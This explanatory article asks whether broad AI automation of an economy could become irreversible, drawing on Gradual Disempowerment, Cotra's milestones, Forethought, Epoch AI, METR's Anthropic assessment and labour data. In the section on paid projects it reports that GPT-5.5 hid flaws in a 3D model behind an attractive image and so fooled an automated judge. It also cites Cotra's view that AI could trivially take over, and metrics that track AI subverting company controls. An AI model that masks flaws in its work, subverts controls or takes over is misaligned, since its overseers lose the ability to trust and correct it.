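# The irreversibility of broad economic automation by AI

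## What broad automation is, and what would make it irreversible

Broad automation means that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions across an economy, a government and a culture. Some writers argue that people who let this happen may lose the means to undo it, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

If an AI company stopped using AI to design its next model, its engineers would go back to writing the code and running the experiments themselves. The model would come out later than planned, and rivals might get ahead. But customers would still have the current model, and the chief executive could reverse the decision a month later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a small step of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it will wait 14 days before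 it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve later ones.

Suppose a country has had AI in its banks, hospitals, tax office and farms for a generation, and tries to stop. AI approves the loans, reads the scans, assesses the tax returns and steers the machines that sow and harvest. The staff who once did this work have retired, and their successors never learned how. Thousands of owners run the banks and farms, so no single official can order them all to stop, and anyone who did order a shutdown would have to find people to clear the next day's payments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar predicament in finance, medicine and logistics, in which an organisation keeps the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but can still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

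The worry took its present form in early 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing people step by step could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. General news outlets have since covered it, as in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. It is a live question in late 2026 because AI now speeds up its own development. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a delay slows the building of new models but does not make institutions such as hospitals any less dependent on the models they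 already have.

### The terms

The phrase "broad automation" comes partly from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* contrasts automating ordinary labour throughout the economy with automating research and development alone. Epoch AI focuses on economic value and growth, while Kulveit and colleagues consider the economy, the state and culture together. The definition above follows Kulveit and colleagues, because a country that had automated its factories but still ran its courts, schools and newspapers with people would keep several ways to change course.

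"Most of the work" could be measured in tasks, hours, wages or decisions, and these measures may not agree. Broad automation also doesn't have to be complete. People might still repair the machines or mine the materials that go into them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers the limiting case, in which machines carry out all production and can therefore reproduce themselves.

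Earlier machines also replaced people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to judge when to use it. They are concerned about systems that also take over the judgement, leaving displaced workers without more complex work to move up to.

AI research automation is narrower. It means using AI to design and train better AI, and it happens mostly inside a few companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results). The extreme case is what Anthropic and others call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says that nobody has reached that point and that it isn't inevitable.

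The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. At that share, an economy that produces 100 units of income pays about 60 to workers and the other 40 to the owners of capital. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the same economy grew to 300 units while the share fell to 30%, workers would receive 90 units, up from 60. But they would have less economic weight relative to the owners of capital, and perhaps less bargaining power.

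A feedback loop is a process whose result strengthens its own cause. A simple example is a firm that earns money from AI and spends it on more AI. Epoch AI describes a software loop in AI research, in which AI systems that do research on a fixed stock of chips find more efficient algorithms, and these let the same chips run more such systems to look for further improvements. An economy-wide loop runs through investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) observes that workers supply an economy with savings as well as labour, and that their savings can help pay for the machines that displace them. It defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which automation can finance its own further development without any saving out of wages.

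Politics can also create a feedback loop if companies that profit from replacing people spend part of that profit promoting laws and opinions that favour more automation. But a feedback loop is only pressure in one direction, and it may weaken if chips, power or customers run short. Even if the loop is strong, people might still be able to reverse automation if they decided to.

### What "irreversible" can mean

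Environmental scientists have used the word "irreversible" for decades without agreeing on what it means. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 articles in which irreversibility or reversibility was a substantive concept and found that about three quarters gave no explicit definition. In a trivial sense, everything is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that because time runs one way, a couple who spent July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. A useful claim of irreversibility has to specify which condition people cannot restore, and over what period.

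A change is irreversible in the strictest sense, which Buhr and colleagues call "categorical", when reversing it is physically impossible. Extinction is their plainest example. Equally plain examples are hard to find in automation. If nobody in a country could run a payments system by hand, the country could still train people to do it, given enough years. Automation would be categorically irreversible if nobody were able to switch the machines off. Deaths caused by dropping automated farming overnight would also be irreversible in this sense, although a slower withdrawal might have avoided them.

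Much more often, reversal is possible but costly. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may be a matter of degree, with reversal ranging from expensive to prohibitively expensive to impossible. Reversing automation could involve two kinds of cost. The first is the one-time cost of retraining staff, rebuilding offices and rewriting procedures. The second recurs every year, because people may produce less than the AI did, or produce it at a higher price.

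*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a model of the recurring kind. It compares what a person and an AI system cost an organisation for a given task, including an allowance for the risks of each, and assumes that switching costs nothing. Once the AI system is strictly cheaper, the cheapest arrangement never returns the task to that person, as long as human costs and the organisation's constraints don't change. Better-trained workers, a rise in the risks of AI or a new regulation could return the task to the person, and the paper states that "irreversibility is not absolute".

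The cost of reversing automation also depends on the time allowed. Buhr and colleagues cite climate research that distinguishes a political time horizon of decades from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A government with four years in office might rightly call the replacement of human tax inspectors irreversible, but the word would be misleading if a thirty-year programme could bring them back at tolerable expense.

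Some reversals are possible and affordable but still do not happen, because nobody able to carry them out will do so. These can be called politically blocked, though firms sometimes do the blocking. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case in which every firm would earn more if all of them held back from replacing workers, but no voluntary agreement to hold back can last because each firm gains by breaking it. Rivalry between states can work in a similar way. WSOC-TV quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason Amodei gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That remark is about developing AI rather than using it, but a country that feared falling behind its neighbours could reason the same way about automating its whole economy. Political blocks do sometimes lift, after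 an election or a bad accident, but people living under one that will last fifty years may find it hard to tell from a permanent one.

These senses call for different responses, so it matters which one a writer means. Money and preparation can lower the cost of reversal. They do little when reversal is blocked for lack of a law or agreement that binds everyone at once. If reversal would be physically impossible, the only option is to avoid reaching that point.

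Writing about the long-term future uses "irreversible" in a still stronger sense. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any realistic mechanism for restoring that influence. People might remain numerous, healthy and rich throughout. This definition doesn't require the automation itself to be irreversible, and irreversible automation doesn't always bring disempowerment. A country could find it far too costly to take AI out of its banks and still decide who owns the banks, what rules they follow and who receives the profits. It is also at least conceivable that people in another country could technically take the work back tomorrow, but that no institution able to order this would still answer to them.

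The stronger claim, that a society will never regain control, is also harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence. If a society has not regained control after forty years, anyone who says it never will must still explain why every realistic route back would stay closed.

### Three degrees of reversal

"Reversal" needs as careful a definition as "irreversible", because people who disagree about whether a country could always turn the AI off may be thinking of different acts.

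The mildest form of reversal is changing the supplier. A hospital might replace one company's scan-reading system with another's, or with one it runs on its own computers. This can free it from a vendor that has raised its prices or gone bankrupt. But reading the scans is still automated, and if the problem is a fault that all such systems share, changing the supplier won't fix it.

Giving the work back to people is much harder because it requires fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures needed to do a task if AI is withdrawn. CBS News gives the example of an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., which replaces its staff with robots because its competitor has done the same, and asks how long the finer points of hammer-making would survive. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a similar idea in a mathematical model. In the model, people relearn a skill at a rate that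 depends on how much of it they still have, so a skill close to zero hardly recovers, and policy alone cannot restore it. The model does not establish whether real skills behave this way.

A country can also stop doing the work altogether. This is sometimes the easiest option, since much of what AI does may exist only because AI made it cheap. A firm could quickly stop rewriting advertisements for each reader, for example, but a country can't give up essential work such as harvesting crops.

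Whether automation is irreversible has no single yes-or-no answer, because it depends on both the degree of reversal and the sense of irreversibility. In the tax office example, changing the supplier might be cheap but politically blocked if the present supplier has powerful friends. Giving the assessments back to human inspectors might be legal and popular but take fifteen years. Abandoning assessments altogether would leave the state short of money for everything else, including retraining inspectors. The answers would differ for a farm or a bank, and might differ for a neighbouring country's tax office.

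### Irreversible and bad

Irreversible automation is not necessarily bad. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also judges it. In ordinary speech, people tend to imply the judgement without stating it. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but which hardly anyone would take special precautions to prevent. Irreversibility counts against a change only if the change makes things significantly worse.

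Electricity is the closer comparison. A modern city could not give it up without closing its hospitals and emptying its tall buildings, so judged by what people would lose in reversing it, the adoption of electricity is about as irreversible as anything people have done. Few regret it. Where it did turn out badly, as with the smoke from coal-fired power stations, people could change nearly everything about electricity without giving it up. They could pass laws, change fuels and build different power stations.

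How much the irreversibility of broad automation matters therefore depends on what people would lose if the result turned out badly. If they still had their votes, their incomes and enough knowledge to rearrange the system, being unable to leave it may trouble them no more than being unable to leave the electricity grid. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that automation might erode those means, so that people would be harmed and lose the ability to remedy the harm at the same time.

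Holding back automation also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein observes that precautions against one permanent loss often cause another, and that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts medicine, science and the reduction of poverty among the benefits of AI. If that is right and automation is delayed by ten years, some of the people who would have benefited from it will die before it arrives.

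## Telling economy-wide automation from automated AI research

AI companies use AI to design better AI, while everyone else uses it for ordinary work. Both processes use the same models, and one may well bring about the other, but they differ in ways that matter for stopping or undoing them.

| | AI research automation | Broad automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The leaders of a few frontier AI companies | Millions of firms, public bodies and households, each for itself |
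| Physical equipment | Data centres full of chips | Data centres, plus robots, vehicles, factories and power plants that mostly don't exist yet |
| Speed | Months per round, roughly the time it takes to train a new model | Years or decades, though office software spreads faster than machinery |
| What outsiders see | Released models, and whatever the companies choose to disclose | Layoffs, new factories and changed services |
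| Who could halt it | One chief executive for one company; all the leading developers, or their governments, for the whole field | No single body, short of a law that binds everyone |

The right-hand column covers a lot of variation. A bank can automate its loan office with software alone, while a farm or a building site needs machines that someone has to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from this difference. Companies can copy software, but manufacturers would still have to build robots, even after a large leap in what robots can do.

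Writers also draw the line between the two processes in different places. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI companies, officials and academics, counts the design and manufacture of better chips as part of AI research and development (R&D). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes only the cycle of choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. The narrower usage fits the table better, because robots that could build and run a chip factory could probably do much other factory work too.

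### Removing all the people

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a test that applies to both economy-wide automation and automated AI research. She asks what would happen to a sector's output if no human could do any of the work in it. In farming, output would fall to zero. Ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle, and people would starve, just as their ancestors would have. Cotra says that removing humans would always have cut output by 100% in every major sector.

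She defines three milestones by how that loss shrinks. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing all the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only hinders someone trying to win as many games as possible per dollar.

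Suppose a sector produces 100 units a year with people and AI together. If it could produce 3 units without people, it has reached adequacy. If it could produce 40 without people but only 30 without AI, it has reached parity. If it could produce 105 without people, it has reached supremacy.

The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machinery, yet farming is nowhere near adequacy. The loss from taking AI out of a sector depends on what people could produce without it, and that can fall very low while the AI still cannot run anything by itself. Reversing automation could therefore become ruinously expensive for a country before any sector had reached even the first of Cotra's milestones.

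Cotra applies the test to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the others. These are AI research and AI production, which covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Each sector has three thresholds, so there are six milestones in total.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already had. But she thinks that if teams of AI agents replaced every researcher today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, when the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Supremacy would follow within another year. She expects AI production to reach the three milestones later, mainly because it would take time to roll AI out to enough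 places and manufacture enough machines for it to operate.

These are one forecaster's guesses, and they depend a good deal on the definitions. Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast. In an earlier post, she called AI research fully automated once a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She now places that standard somewhat beyond parity.

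The last milestone has the gravest implications for reversal. By the time AI production reaches supremacy, Cotra writes, every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. That is well beyond self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves with no human work, which she gives better-than-even odds of arriving within ten years in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

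### Three feedback loops

Automated chipmaking falls between automated AI research and an automated economy. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill examine it in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They identify three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, which is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities that comes from AI improving AI.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build the next AI system. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking that researchers now do at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which supplies the machines to make them. Better chips allow better AI, which designs still better chips. Each round takes many months because factories must adopt the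 new technology and then produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so AI increases the number of chips as well as their quality. New factories take years to build.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate the training data themselves. Chip research is harder for AI companies to learn, because its specialists work elsewhere and often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production involves the widest range of physical tasks, and robotics has progressed slowly.

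The earlier loops would probably keep running as the later ones started. According to Forethought, who gained power would depend on which loops an explosion needed. If software alone were enough, the explosion would most likely happen first in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If it also needed chip technology, countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would share that power. If it needed all three loops, power would spread across the industrial base, and the explosion might heavily involve China and the Gulf states.

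This argument is about owners and countries. Ordinary people might not keep any power in the third case, since robots would be doing the factory work. The wider spread also makes the production loop harder to stop than the software loop. A handful of companies in one country could agree to stop the software loop, or one government could make them. Stopping the production loop would require several rival states and many industries to act together.

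### Where most of the value lies

If companies and governments gain most from automating research, they will concentrate on it, and the rest of the economy may change late. Epoch AI argues for the opposite order, largely from historical figures. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and by Epoch AI's estimate, public and private R&D accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half of the growth. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A company that wants to sell AI would therefore do better to automate ordinary jobs, especially since much of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it.

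Epoch AI also doubts that research will be automated early. It reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that only six of them, and only one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do all of these tasks could also do most other jobs.

But AI research may be better suited to automation than most research. It is done on computers, without physical lab work. The people who do it earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the AI were expensive to run. It also tolerates mistakes better than work such as surgery, because a hundred failed experiments matter little if the next one works. Few rules require a human to do it, and AI companies know the job better than any other.

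Automation can also have military value. A government might gain more income from automating shops and offices but more military power from automating research on AI, chips and weapons. If it feared its neighbours, it might well choose to automate the research.

The two sides also disagree about whether software research can keep speeding up by itself. Epoch AI thinks a runaway software loop would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But it expects research to need experiments too, and experiments need chips, so progress would slow until someone built more. Epoch AI adds that programmers have automated parts of their work for years without any explosion in research. That argument was stronger when coding tools were weaker, and the most detailed evidence from inside an AI company now suggests the opposite.

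### What METR found at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw data on training and computing power, studied the results of unreleased models and interviewed employees.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though Infobae notes that METR considered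 this figure very uncertain and thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

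Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger number in informal polls, saying on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips to run it on.

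Humans remain in control of the research and use the models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR's assessment weakens the idea that partly automated research brings only marginal gains, but it does not refute Epoch AI on the need for chips. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

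Outsiders can check very little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, a general call for openness would not easily fix the problem, because rivals could copy the acceleration using the same facts the public needs to judge it.

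Anthropic's account had been milder than METR's. Its public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below double and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

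Experiments are also difficult, because a fair comparison needs some people to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its study because they didn't want to do so. METR thought their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. Their reluctance is also weak evidence that automation could be hard to reverse. Engineers at an AI company could go back to writing code by hand, but some might leave instead.

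Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would show more than benchmarks do. Companies could record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of R&D spending goes on capital such as chips. They could also log the high-stakes decisions in which they use AI, the permissions they give it, and any incidents in which it subverts their controls. No single metric is reliable, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading them together. If a company used AI for more important decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work, that would be a bad sign even if each trend looked tolerable alone. Companies could give some of the figures to governments in confidence, or as totals for the whole industry, which might avoid part of the problem that McCandlish describes. Epoch AI instead lists over sixty tasks in AI R&D and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current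 AI automates it.

But more data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups could fit the same new evidence into their views.

### Whether the broad case is harder to detect

Broad automation is arguably harder to detect than automated AI research, partly because it has no clear threshold. An insurer might hand its claims processing to AI, then a hospital its appointment letters, then a ministry the first drafts of its regulations. Each decision is small, sensible and quite possibly public, but nobody is responsible for tracking the total. For AI research, a company can set a threshold in advance, and an outside evaluator can argue about whether its models have crossed it.

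Yet almost everything else about economy-wide automation is easier to see. People know when they have lost their jobs, and a robot factory is hard to hide. Epoch AI expects automation to be "diffuse and salient", with waves of disruption that change public opinion well before AI has its most dramatic effects. Labour statistics will pick up some of this, despite their faults.

Automated research could give much less warning. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. Something like the early part of this may have happened on a small scale. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only if you count models the company hasn't released.

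Faster research also leaves less time to respond. If AI is improving at twice its former pace, it will make what used to be three years of progress in the 18 months a legislature might take to pass a law. Broad automation would usually leave more time, because firms have to buy equipment, change their procedures and persuade customers.

So the claim that broad automation is harder to detect is mostly wrong about the automation itself, but more persuasive about losing the ability to reverse it. A newspaper can report that a hospital has cut its radiology staff by half. It is much harder to find out whether the remaining staff could read all the scans if the AI failed, and the hospital may not know either.

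### Whether it is harder to reverse

The case for irreversibility is stronger for economy-wide automation than for automated AI research. A company's leaders can slow its own research whenever they choose, as Anthropic did with its training delay and 14-day wait. No one can make a comparable decision for a whole economy, where an employer who rehires people may lose customers to rivals that don't.

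But briefly stopping one company does not stop the field. Anthropic's rivals have their own training runs, and its decision does not oblige them to wait.

A joint slowdown would do more but is harder to arrange. When Amodei called for one in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Still, it would need agreement from at most a roomful of people, far fewer than make the decisions about broad automation.

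A halt in research would stop companies from building more capable systems, but the existing ones would remain, along with the knowledge of how to make them. In that sense, research automation is hard to reverse even though it is easy to stop. Broad automation is hard to stop, but individual offices might be able to reverse much of it where people still know how to do the work.

### How automated research could lead to broad automation

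Better AI makes it cheaper to replace people in work outside AI research. At the end of Cotra's sequence, systems produced by automated research could learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Factory automation would then be limited by the supply of machines, since the AI to run them would already exist.

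A shortage of chips could also give companies a reason to automate the wider economy. Forethought expects companies to begin with improvements in software, because these bring the quickest gains, and to move on to chip design and production as the easy gains run out. Epoch AI starts out more sceptical but reaches a similar conclusion. On its account, if a lack of chips stalls automated research and so prevents a sudden software explosion, AI can speed up the supply of chips only if companies deploy it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably also in the industries that supply it, such as mining, power and transport.

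The second stage would still take time, because robots and factories have to be built before the machines can make more of either in large numbers. That delay might give governments a few years in which they had seen what automated research could do but did not yet depend on automated industry. The delay would be much shorter for office work, where a new model can replace an old one through the same software, and a bank or tax office might hand over its remaining human tasks within months.

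Broad automation can also advance without a sudden acceleration in AI research. Epoch AI expects steady growth in computing power to let AI do more kinds of tasks, and employers to adopt it as its abilities grow, over several years or even decades.

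## Measuring how far automation has gone

No single statistic measures how much of an economy AI runs, so researchers estimate this from tests of AI's abilities, logs of how people use it, and payroll data. Even combined, these sources don't show who makes the decisions, and people could lose control over decisions while keeping their jobs and pay.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI can do freelance work to a standard that a client would pay for. It uses 240 projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses, that professionals had already completed. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the percentage of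 projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or about 6 of the 240 projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

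Better tools account for some of the early rise. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave the model a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. But an employer could set up the same tools, so the rise reflects what AI can do in practice.

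The index covers only some remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that need contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. Leaving out work that involves client contact probably raises AI's score above what it would be across all remote work, while leaving out back-end programming probably lowers it.

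The automation rate also gives every project equal weight, whatever its price. Suppose one project costs $100 and another $900, and AI can do only the cheaper one, for $10. The automation rate is 50%, but the buyer's total bill falls by only 9%, from $1,000 to $910. Mazeika and colleagues call this percentage fall in the bill "autoflation" and report it separately.

AI does not necessarily take over short jobs first. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

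How much of a model's work is acceptable depends on how strict the client is. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 earned 82% of the marks on average (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The leading models had averaged 65% in an earlier round, described in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Work that earns 82% may save a great deal of time, but someone who knows the job still has to find and repair the other 18%.

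Employers may be tempted to have AI check the work as well, which could lead them to believe they have automated far more than they have and to lay off people they still need. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then overestimated the automation rate of two newer models by 2.3 and 2.9 times. One of these, GPT-5.5, had produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and masked the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to see the flaws.

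### Usage

A high score shows what an employer could automate, while surveys and logs give some idea of what people have handed over to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of US workers use AI. But such surveys can put someone who asks a chatbot one question a month in the same category as someone who uses one all day.

The Anthropic Economic Index has more detail. It matches requests to Claude with a standard list of tasks in American occupations, and separates requests that substitute for a person's work from those that complement it. The March 2025 release, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use for their main results, covers only Anthropic's consumer app. Later releases add requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. This addition matters because an insurer using Claude to process a million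 claims would probably send them that way.

Logs like these cover only one company's models and don't show what users do after the conversation ends. Someone who asks for a draft letter and then rewrites every line may look the same in the log as someone who sends the draft unread.

Spending on freelancers shows that rising AI use does more than remove work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be paying people to do different work with AI, even as AI becomes able to do more of the old work on its own.

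### Young workers

The clearest sign of a change in employment comes from data held by the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how easily language models could automate their tasks, and compared workers of different ages.

They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group ended with 89 and the other with 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The 19% is therefore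 a gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, though an earlier version of the study used a different method and found 13% for that month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

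It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It also shrinks when the researchers control for education. Exposed occupations may employ more graduates, so a weak market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the knowledge people acquire at university, controlling for education would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

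But the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. It has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal. AI plausibly explains a good part of the gap, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

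The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This may lead to a shortage of experienced staff later, since fewer young people are getting the junior jobs where they would gain experience. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the comparison monthly in its Canaries Dashboard, so any further widening should show up fairly quickly.

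### Layoffs, unemployment and the labour share

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI miss automation that happens through attrition. If ten people leave a claims department and the insurer replaces none of them, it has laid nobody off. The counts also depend on the reasons employers give. A chief executive who wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts that falling sales made necessary, while another may blame falling sales to avoid a row over AI.

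The unemployment rate counts as unemployed only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to work for an insurer but now works in a café counts as employed. Another who has gone back to university and isn't looking for work is left out of the rate. Unemployment could therefore stay low for years while AI took over the jobs these graduates had trained for.

The labour share avoids some of these problems because it measures income. If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, and their owners keep the gains, the share should fall. But it covers a whole country, so higher pay for experienced workers can hide lower employment among young ones. The US share has been so stable that a change might take a long time to appear, and researchers would then have to separate AI's effect from those of taxes, trade and everything else that affects pay and profits.

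### Why good figures can come before a collapse

Rising wages don't prove that workers are safe either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) simulates economies approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. In some of the simulations, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each of which takes a worker or a machine one hour. There are 100 workers and 500 machines. Workers can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones. A worker's hourly pay equals what one more worker would add to output.

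| Tasks automated | Units produced per hour | Pay per worker, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.1 |

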